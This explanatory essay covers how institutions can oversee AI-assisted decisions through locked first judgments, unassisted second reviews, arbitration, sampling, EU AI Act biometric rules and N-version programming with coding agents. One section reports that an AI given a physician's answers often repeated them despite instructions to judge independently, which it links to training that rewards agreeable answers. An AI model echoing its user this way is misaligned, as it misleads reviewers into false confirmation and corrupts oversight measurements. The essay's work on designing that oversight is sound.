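The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher, and chance is a less likely explanation. So recording a judgment first doesn't seem to raise average accuracy. The AI alone scored 87%, and when an AI outperforms its users on average, almost anything that makes them defer to it will raise their average. The AI's output contained no planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence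 of how many errors each group would have caught.

Comparing physicians' first answers with their final ones revealed some harm. After consulting the AI, physicians scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lower in 12 (8%). A hospital that kept only final answers would have missed those 12 declines.

The procedure took longer here than among the radiologists. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they saw the AI's output after recording their own judgment, and 631 seconds when they saw it first. Without the six physicians who skipped parts of the procedure, the difference rises to 92 seconds, about 15% of the time a case took.

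Average scores also leave out what happens to people who never form a first view. Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, argues that trainee doctors who always start from an AI's list of diagnoses may never learn to write their own. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test this claim, but it gives a teaching hospital a reason to accept slightly lower scores today.

### Keeping the AI independent of the reviewer

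In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often failed to do so. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had been given the physician's answers, and in only 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

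The researchers ran this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, the sample is small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the difference for diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance, and it has a plausible cause. A language model generates its answer from its entire input, including any part it has been told to disregard. Training can add to the problem by rewarding answers that people like, and people often like answers that agree with them.

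Suppose the official in the depot case had relied on the old map and estimated one flood in 200 years. If the official gives the model that estimate along with the file, the model may return a similar one. The official would take this as confirmation and sign with more confidence, although the model had mostly repeated the official's own mistake. Sharing the estimate would also spoil the agency's measurements, because the reviewer's and the AI's errors would appear correlated when the AI had copied the reviewer.

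The reviewer and the AI must each reach a judgment without seeing the other's, and telling the AI to be independent isn't enough. The AI should receive only the raw case, in a session with no memory of the reviewer's earlier conversations, and the software should store its answer before anyone compares the two. If the institution also wants the AI to criticise the reviewer's reasoning, which may be useful but isn't a second opinion, it can show the AI that reasoning in a new session once both answers are locked.

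### When forcing people to think does not help

A 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, with a sample of 373, tested three forcing functions on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. None reduced the bias that AI recommendations had introduced, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), and the failure was most marked among participants with a low need for cognition. The result is evidence against forcing functions in general more than against locked first entries in particular, but it comes from the kind of high-stakes judgment that institutions want to protect.

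One possible explanation is that thinking harder helps only when people can check the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people relied less on wrong advice when they saw only part of the AI's explanation. Their tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. A careful person can check suggestions for these tasks on the spot, but can't do the same for a prediction that a patient will become violent.

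Changing what the AI reveals may work better for such decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. In the depot case, the reveal could show "recent gauge readings exceed the mapped level" and leave out "refuse the licence".

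Adding more prompts is less promising. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. A question about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without making the work feel harder, but adding a second question, about what would happen if a step in the plan changed, may have been useless or even harmful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found something similar when they tested warnings about manipulative chatbot advice on 150 participants. Participants without warnings followed 71.7% of that advice. Timely warnings cut this to 53.7%, but when participants also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0%, which was not statistically distinguishable from having no warning. Each group had only 30 members, so this doesn't prove that writing did harm, but it does suggest limiting the form to one judgment, one reason and one level of confidence.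 *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, notes that some research has found that forcing can worsen automation bias.

### How the procedure fails, and how the records show it

Reviewers under time pressure may treat the first entry as a formality, clicking whatever unlocks the AI's output and thinking about the case afterwards, if at all. Token entries are short, arrive within seconds of opening the file, repeat the same phrases, or carry the same confidence level every time. The best evidence that entries are token is their accuracy. If a reviewer's first entries are much less accurate than the decisions they make when no AI is available, the reviewer isn't trying to decide before seeing the output.

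Default values make token entries easier to submit and harder to detect. In the radiology study, about three quarters of the likelihood estimates were 0%, the slider's starting value. Many of these were probably sincere, since most findings were absent, but Fogliato and colleagues couldn't tell which, so a form should start blank. In the clinical trial, some physicians skipped writing answers for the AI to see and pasted in only the case. Software that withholds the AI's output until the entry is complete would prevent this.

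An institution can also withhold the AI's output in a random 5% of cases and let the reviewer's first entry stand as the decision. Reviewers then have a reason to take every first entry seriously, because any of them may be final. Those cases lose whatever help the AI would have given, so the method suits decisions that someone can correct later.

The opposite failure is stubbornness. People defend a view once they have committed to it, because reopening a finished case takes effort and admitting a mistake is unpleasant. The eight radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they almost certainly ignored much correct advice. In the records, stubbornness appears as a low rate of switching when the AI was right and the first entry was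 wrong. A low rate of switching overall is weaker evidence, because a reviewer who is usually right in disagreements should seldom switch.

Requiring reviewers to explain why they kept their first judgment makes it less comfortable to be stubborn. Software can show only the points where the reviewer and the AI disagree, so the reviewer doesn't have to work through the whole case again. For serious cases, Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking a second radiologist when the first disagrees with a high-confidence AI result.

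The procedure fails if reviewers record an honest first judgment and then abandon it whenever the AI disagrees. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a 2025 study in which primary-care physicians switched to the AI's recommendation in nearly two thirds of conflicts over mental health treatment. It also cites a review that found up to 30% of physicians reversed correct diagnoses after wrong AI suggestions under time pressure. The reversals of correct diagnoses are alarming, but the two-thirds figure alone isn't, since switching that often would be reasonable if the AI were right in about two thirds of conflicts.

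To detect wholesale switching, the institution compares how often reviewers switch when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. In the example of 1,000 cases, the rates were 60% and 40%, so the reviewers could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Rates of 95% and 93% would mean that they hardly could. The institution can also check the reviewers' written reasons, even when it doesn't know the right answers. Reviewers who switch wholesale tend to repeat the AI's wording and cite nothing from the file that the AI didn't mention. Asking reviewers to name the fact that changed their mind, and the page where they found it, at least makes them return to the file before they switch.

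## Arranging a second review by someone who has not used AI

Under a judgment-first procedure, the person who sees the AI's output also makes the final decision, so the protection fails whenever that person defers to the AI. An unassisted second review adds a colleague who judges the case without using AI. The decision stands if the two reviewers agree and goes to arbitration if they don't. In the depot case, the official could keep using the model while a colleague worked out the flood risk from the river records.

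The formula for joint misses implies that a fairly weak second reviewer can still be useful if they miss different errors from the first reviewer. Most of the design work therefore goes into keeping the two reviews independent.

### Five conditions for independence

1. The second reviewer is a different person. Someone who returns to their own case a week later will remember what they decided and roughly why.
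2. They work from the original evidence. If the official hands over a file with the old flood map in it, the colleague will probably rely on the same map. The colleague needs the power to request documents that the first reviewer never looked at, such as recent gauge readings.
3. They see neither the AI's output nor the first conclusion. Software can hide both and still give the answer away. If an agency sends only approvals for second review, the reviewer knows on opening the file that the first one approved. The agency can prevent this by mixing in some refusals.
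4. Their career does not depend on the first reviewer, who should not appraise them, assign their work or sit on their promotion panel. Two officials who check each other's cases every week also have a reason to go easy on each other, so it is better to assign second reviewers at random.
5. They record and lock a judgment, with reasons, before anyone compares the two. Otherwise a quick chat can settle a disagreement before anyone has counted it.

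### Medication checks that only looked independent

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar rule. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out from the prescription what the drug and dose should be. In a primed check, the first nurse mentions the drug or dose, and the second checks whether it seems right.

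In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses, explained what independence meant, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. Nurses independently checked 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%. They did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none on the other 231. Counting only whether two nurses took part would have put compliance at over 90%.

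The checks had no measurable benefit. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did the required check and 71 when they did not. The definition of error was broad and included departures from hospital policy. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. The researchers could not tell whether independence would have helped, because only 36 checks were independent.

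Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. Error rates were lower for those doses, at 29 per 100 against 37 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so independence doesn't explain the difference. Nurses may have asked for help when something worried them, and a colleague who knows there is a specific doubt probably looks harder. Careful nurses may also ask more often.

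The wider evidence is limited. Of the 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Three of the 13 were of good quality, and one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. That is reasonable, since a lack of good studies is not evidence that the checks fail. A randomised simulation with planted errors gives this position some support. In it, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check caught the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group, though two thirds of the double-checking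 pairs still missed them.

The results can be worse under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors occurred before the nurses' double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten of which looked at why nurses skip or weaken double-checks. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse nearby. They also cite earlier research suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation, and that each checker may rely on the other to be careful. Better training alone is unlikely to fix most of these problems. In an office, it helps if the second reviewer always receives the case from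 a registry or software rather than from the first reviewer, who might mention what they found.

### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening offers much better evidence, because the programmes are large, the readings are separate, and a biopsy can later show who was right. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read every mammogram, and neither sees the other's reading. If both find it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for further tests.

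In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) added an AI system to this routine as a third reader. The trial, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women. The radiologists did their first readings without seeing the AI's results. Any of the three readers could send a case to discussion, so the researchers could work out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found.

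| Who did the first readings | Women sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI raised the number of cancers found by 4%. It also sent 21% more women to discussion, but radiologists ruled out most of the extra alarms there, and recalls fell by 4%. For every 100,000 women screened, a hospital would save 100,000 readings and hold 1,562 more discussions. If a discussion took each of the two radiologists five times as long as a reading, the extra discussions would use up about 16% of the time saved.

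AI alone did about as well as two radiologists at finding cancer and nearly halved the recalls, although radiologists still held the discussions. These results clearly support giving AI one of the two roles. The radiologists read without AI, so the results also show the benefits and burdens of adding unassisted judgment. Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers and led to 695 more recalls. Adding a second found eight more cancers, with another 160 recalls and 1,030 more discussions. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the trial.

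An institution that keeps one unassisted reviewer should also make sure it keeps a good one. In the Danish programme studied in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, and the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when AI replaced the second reader.

### MASAI and its final results

A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI differently. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read about 90% of the examinations. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious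 areas for the radiologists. Their readings were therefore assisted.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that among 105,915 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44.2%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

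In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both gave 98.5% of healthy women a correct all-clear.

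In most of these examinations, one radiologist with AI replaced two without it, and patients appear to have been no worse off and probably better off. Anyone who proposes unassisted review on grounds of accuracy alone has to account for this result.

### What the screening trials leave untested

Neither trial paired an AI-assisted reviewer with an unassisted one, the arrangement most offices would introduce if their staff already use AI. ScreenTrustCAD comes close with its three separate readers, but no human reader had seen the AI's output before the first reading. MASAI compared whole procedures, so it doesn't show what an unassisted second reader would have added to the AI-supported one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

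ScreenTrustCAD also could not count the cancers that all three readers missed, because women went on to further tests only if at least one reader had flagged them. Without that count, nobody can calculate how strongly the AI's misses correlate with the radiologists', which affects how much a second review helps. The researchers planned a follow-up to look for the missed cancers.

The radiologists in Stockholm had a median of 17 years' experience. Radiologists who learn the job beside an AI may not find the same 15 extra cancers when they read alone. The hospital left out women with breast implants because nobody had validated the AI for them. That was sensible, but an unassisted reviewer is most valuable when the AI is unsuited to a case and nobody has noticed.

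Finally, a mammography AI only outlines an area and gives a score, whereas a language model might write two persuasive pages on why a chemicals depot is harmless. Hospitals also discover many of their mistakes through biopsies and follow-up, but a licensing agency may not learn that it misjudged a flood risk until a flood happens decades later.

### How second readers treat a first opinion

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the second reviewer sees the first opinion. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram came with marks from a first reader, chosen at random to be an AI or one of five radiologists. In a random half of the cases, the second reader was also told whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist.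 The second reader made the final decision.

Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI's first reading and 85.0% after a human's. The AI caused most of this gap by raising more false alarms. But when the researchers compared first opinions that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI's opinion as after a human's. Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who had made them and 13.6% when they did not.

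This is the opposite of what automation bias would predict, but two things limit what we can conclude from it. The second readers had good reason to be suspicious of the AI, because they had received a summary of its performance and typical failures, and it was noticeably less accurate than the human first readers. Users of a more impressive tool may not share that suspicion. Also, most of the benefit came from deleting false alarms rather than finding cancers that the AI had missed.

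Suspicion also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct findings of cancer, all of them from the AI and none from human colleagues.

In 52 readings, the first reader, whether AI or human, had missed a cancer. The second reader found it in 20 of those readings and missed it again in 32, or 62%. Some of those cancers were simply hard to see, and the experiment had no group of second readers who worked without seeing the first opinion, so it can't show how many of the 32 such readers would have caught. But missing 62% of these cancers again is a poor use of a second specialist's time, and it gives institutions good reason to try hiding the first opinion.

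### How many cases go to arbitration

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The first reviewer, who uses AI, gets 10% wrong, and the unassisted second reviewer gets 20% wrong. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

share of cases in arbitration = p₁ + p₂ − 2 × P(both wrong)

If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases, and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 26% go to arbitration. If the errors correlate at 0.25, both are wrong in 5% of cases and 20% go to arbitration.

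| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, nobody notices | 20 | 50 |
| Only the first reviewer wrong | 80 | 50 |
| Only the second reviewer wrong | 180 | 150 |
| Cases in arbitration | 260 | 200 |
| Final errors if the arbitrator is right 85% of the time | 59 | 80 |

The right-hand column has more final errors because the two reviewers make the same mistakes more often. But 60 fewer cases need a third person, so a manager who watched only the arbitration rate would prefer it. A falling arbitration rate may mean that reviewers are getting better, or that the second reviewer has started to hear what the first one thinks. The agency can find out which by planting cases with known answers.

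The example also shows how accurate the arbitrator needs to be. With independent errors, the first reviewer is right in 180 of the 260 disputes, or 69%. An arbitrator who is right less often than that leaves the agency with more errors than if it had not hired a second reviewer. With correlated errors, the threshold rises to 75%. Disputes tend to be the difficult cases, so an arbitrator's usual accuracy may overstate how well they will do.

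Arbitration also takes time. If a second review takes one hour and an arbitration takes two, 1,000 cases require 1,000 hours of second review. If errors are independent, they also require 520 hours of arbitration.

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, give a simple way to count the human work in such schemes. If the first two readings disagree on a share α of cases, two people plus an arbitrator need 2 + α human readings per case, or 1 + α if AI does one of the first two readings. In the agency's example, where α is 0.26, that would be 2.26 or 1.26. An agency that can't afford two people per case could therefore have AI do one review by itself and a person do the other without seeing the AI's review. Every case would still get an unassisted human judgment, as in Stockholm.

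AI can disagree with human readers more often than they disagree with each other. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one reader with AI on 275,900 mammogram cases, and the arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Human workload still fell by 44.8% if an arbitration takes as much work as one reading, and by 30.0% if it takes as much as four. Arbitration rates are hard to compare across programmes because Stockholm sends a case to discussion even when both readers have flagged it, while other schemes send only disagreements.

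### Who arbitrates, and who can stop the decision

The simplest way to resolve a disagreement between the two reviewers is to have them discuss it, and a short conversation will clear up a misread date or a missing page. Discussion is a bad way to settle a difference of judgment, because the more senior or more confident person tends to win, and a reviewer who has used AI already has a fluent argument. The reviewers can reasonably be left to agree on facts, but if they still disagree about the outcome, a third person should decide.

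The person who breaks a tie should work under mostly the same conditions as the second reviewer. They read the original evidence, note a provisional view, and only then read the two reviewers' reasons. If they need the AI's output to understand the first reviewer's argument, they should open it last. The agency should not use the same AI model to break ties, because its output would then count twice.

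The arbitrator is also better off not knowing how many people took each side. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists in the discussion could see the AI's marks and scores, and they recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged under standard reading. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that when only the AI had flagged a woman, knowing that two colleagues had found nothing inclined the radiologists to clear her. The trial confirmed 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged in the first readings, and all 19 were where the AI had marked them.

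An institution must also decide what effect a single reviewer's objection has. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 flawed applications and 1,000 sound ones, the earlier error rates apply to both kinds, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Flawed applications approved | Sound applications stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can stop approval | 20 | 280 |
| An arbitrator settles disagreements | 59 | 59 |
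| Approval stops only if both object | 280 | 20 |

Giving each reviewer a veto makes sense when a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong refusal and the applicant can try again. It is a bad rule for decisions such as asylum or bail, where a wrong refusal can do serious harm. In such cases, the institution first has to decide which outcome to protect.

Arbitration can also overrule a correct objection. Baek and colleagues reconstructed arbitration as a majority vote on 6,904 photographs of the retina. An AI and one specialist each gave a reading, and a second specialist's reading broke ties, so the vote corrected a disease the AI had missed only if both specialists saw it. For diabetic retinopathy, on which the specialists mostly agreed, the vote corrected 17 to 20 of the AI's 37 misses, depending on which specialists took part. For age-related macular degeneration, on which they agreed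 much less, it corrected 2 to 20 of 67. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI, and the same specialists' readings helped to set the correct answers, which favors the specialists in the comparison.

A real arbitrator can do better than a vote by reading the reviewers' reasons. For serious decisions, a good compromise is to let either reviewer hold the case and allow the arbitrator to release it only by answering the objection in writing. If the second reviewer in the depot case writes that the gauge readings exceed the mapped flood level, the arbitrator has to address those readings and can't simply reply that the first assessment was thorough.

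### Every case or a sample

A second review of every case can prevent errors in all of them, while a second review of a sample mostly measures how common errors are. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 2% of them wrong, and sends a random 5% for second review. The sample will contain about 10 of the 200 wrong decisions, and the other 190 will go out without a second review. For a twentieth of the cost of reviewing every case, the agency learns that its error rate is probably between 1% and 4%, provided that second review and arbitration find the errors in the sample. First reviewers may also take more care if they don't know which cases someone will check.

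For most institutions, the practical approach is to review every case in a small class of grave decisions and a random sample of the rest. The AI should not be the only one to decide which cases belong in that class. In the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored as most suspicious. This works well for finding cancer but poorly for finding the AI's mistakes, because a tumour that the AI misses with a low score is seen by only one radiologist.

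Having people review only the cases on which the AI is unsure has a related weakness. The journalist Amerigo Allegretto reported on a Dutch study in which this approach cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many cancers they found, but the radiologists made more mistakes on the cases the AI was unsure about. Human review is therefore least reliable on the cases sent to people, and nobody checks the AI's confident errors.

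There is little direct evidence comparing checking everything with checking only the riskiest items. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked all drugs. But units with no check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differ in other ways, or some are more willing to report their errors.

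### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera footage to a database. From 2 December 2027, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*).

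The requirement has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. People can lose their liberty because of a false match in these areas, so the rule may offer the least protection where it is most needed, depending on how many countries use the exception.

Like the rest of Article 14, paragraph 5 does not require anyone to work without AI. Both verifiers can start from the system's match, look at its score, and use another model to compare the faces. Recital 73, part of the preamble that helps to interpret the Act, loosens the rule further. One of the two may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically. "Separately" probably rules out a single joint glance at the screen, but the text doesn't require the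 first person's answer to be hidden from the second. The nurses in Sydney could have met a similar standard with a primed check.

The article requires "at least two" people to confirm a match but has no rule for disagreements. If two people review the match, one refusal appears to block any action, but the organisation could keep asking other staff until it had two confirmations. To prevent this, its internal rules should require staff to record every refusal and send it to arbitration.

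Two conscientious verifiers can make the same mistake if the database search has turned up a lookalike, as it did in the Mayfield case, because both see the same one. An organisation that wanted an unassisted judgment could give the second verifier the camera image and eight photographs, including the system's match, without scores and with the option to choose none. It should leave the match out of some sets to learn how often verifiers pick somebody anyway.

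## Requiring different AI tools, and what N-version programming showed

Unassisted second reviews take staff time, and an agency may not have enough reviewers even for a sample of its cases. If both reviewers are going to use AI, the agency can at least require them to use different tools, in the hope that one will be right where the other is wrong. Under such a diversity mandate, a second official in the depot case would run the file through a model from another company.

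A second model helps only if it doesn't also accept the old flood map, and coming from a different supplier is little evidence that it won't. Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades, because they once hoped separately written programs would contain different errors.

### Voting among separately written programs

In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all N versions on every input and takes the majority's answer. With three versions, the majority is still right if one version is wrong. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, so interest came mostly from builders of safety-critical systems; language models have now made extra versions cheap.

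Suppose each of three versions fails on an input with probability p. The vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each version fails 10% of the time, the vote fails 2.8% of the time, and if each fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. Voting reduces failures by a larger factor as the versions improve, which made the method attractive for systems that must almost never fail. If each version fails more than half the time, voting makes failure more likely, because the majority is usually wrong.

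The formula assumes that the versions fail independently.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

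Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, since all those the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Some students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Experience gave little protection, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others also made.

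Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a vote of three, an improvement of about 18 times. The failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed about once per million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times.

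In the reply, Knight and Leveson answer Algirdas Avizienis, an originator of the method, and his former students. These critics had objected that the experiment used a casual classroom process, tested the programs too little and skipped the discipline that proper N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. A NASA-led team had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with programs developed much as the critics recommended. This is a good answer to the charge that poor programming caused the result, but the experiment still tested only one small program. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for that program and that predictions that assume independence may be too optimistic.

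### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If an agency picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, which E denotes, gives:

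P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to AI tools. Suppose 90% of an agency's cases are routine, and a tool picked at random gets 5% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and the tool gets 55% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%. Two such tools would both be wrong in 3.25% of cases, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent, even though neither tool influenced the other. A majority vote of three would be wrong in 6.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% if errors were independent. On the hard cases, the vote would be wrong 57% of the time, slightly more often than a single tool.

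Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If method A finds input x hard to the degree θ_A(x) and method B to the degree θ_B(x), then:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the agency adds a second kind of tool that has the same error rates but finds a different tenth of the cases hard. Both tools would be wrong in only 0.75% of cases, which is less often than if their errors were independent.

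*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes between differences left to chance and what engineers call forced diversity, where a higher authority makes teams use different methods. A diversity mandate applies forced diversity to AI advice. According to this theory, it should aim for tools that tend to fail on different cases, which is a stricter condition than buying them from separate suppliers.

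### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding agents, programs that let a language model write and run code. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents made 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 screening tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

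Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. One condition in the specification is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both had failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

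The researchers then tried all 17,296 combinations of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a vote of three, about a threefold reduction, and 11,844 of the trios (68%) never failed. For independent failures with p = 387.44 / 1,000,000, the voting formula predicts 3p² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45 failures per trio, which would have been about an 860-fold reduction.

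The formula assumes that all programs are equally reliable, but twenty-seven of these never failed and one failed 10,469 times. Using the actual failure rates lowers the prediction to about 0.3, so the uneven rates don't explain the gap.

The worst program and the programs that never failed explain much of the gain from voting. The worst program alone accounted for more than half of all failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each, and the published totals imply that trios drawn from them averaged between 112 and 140, so voting removed only about 20% to 35% of their failures. Of the 11,844 trios that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the third program could not have changed the result. Different mistakes cancelled out in only the other 1,548. The trios that did fail averaged about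 416 failures, more than the average single program.

Ron and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. That conclusion is fair for a developer who can generate three programs cheaply and doesn't know which is bad. The results are less encouraging for oversight, because the vote protected against one unusually bad program much better than against a mistake that many programs shared. The students' trios also failed less often than the agents' (about 40 times per million inputs against 131), even though the students' individual programs failed more often. One shared mistake largely determines the agents' figure, so this is weak evidence that AI agents are less diverse than students, but it gives no reason to think they are more diverse.

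### How often AI models make the same mistake

Most oversight involves reading documents and weighing evidence, not writing geometry programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The questions covered many academic and professional subjects. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

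When two tools give different wrong answers, their disagreement at least warns the reviewer. On Helm, that would happen in about 40% of the cases in which both models are wrong. This can't happen with a yes-or-no decision, because two wrong tools must give the same answer. An agency therefore gets more warning if it asks each tool for an estimate or a reason than if it asks only whether to approve or refuse.

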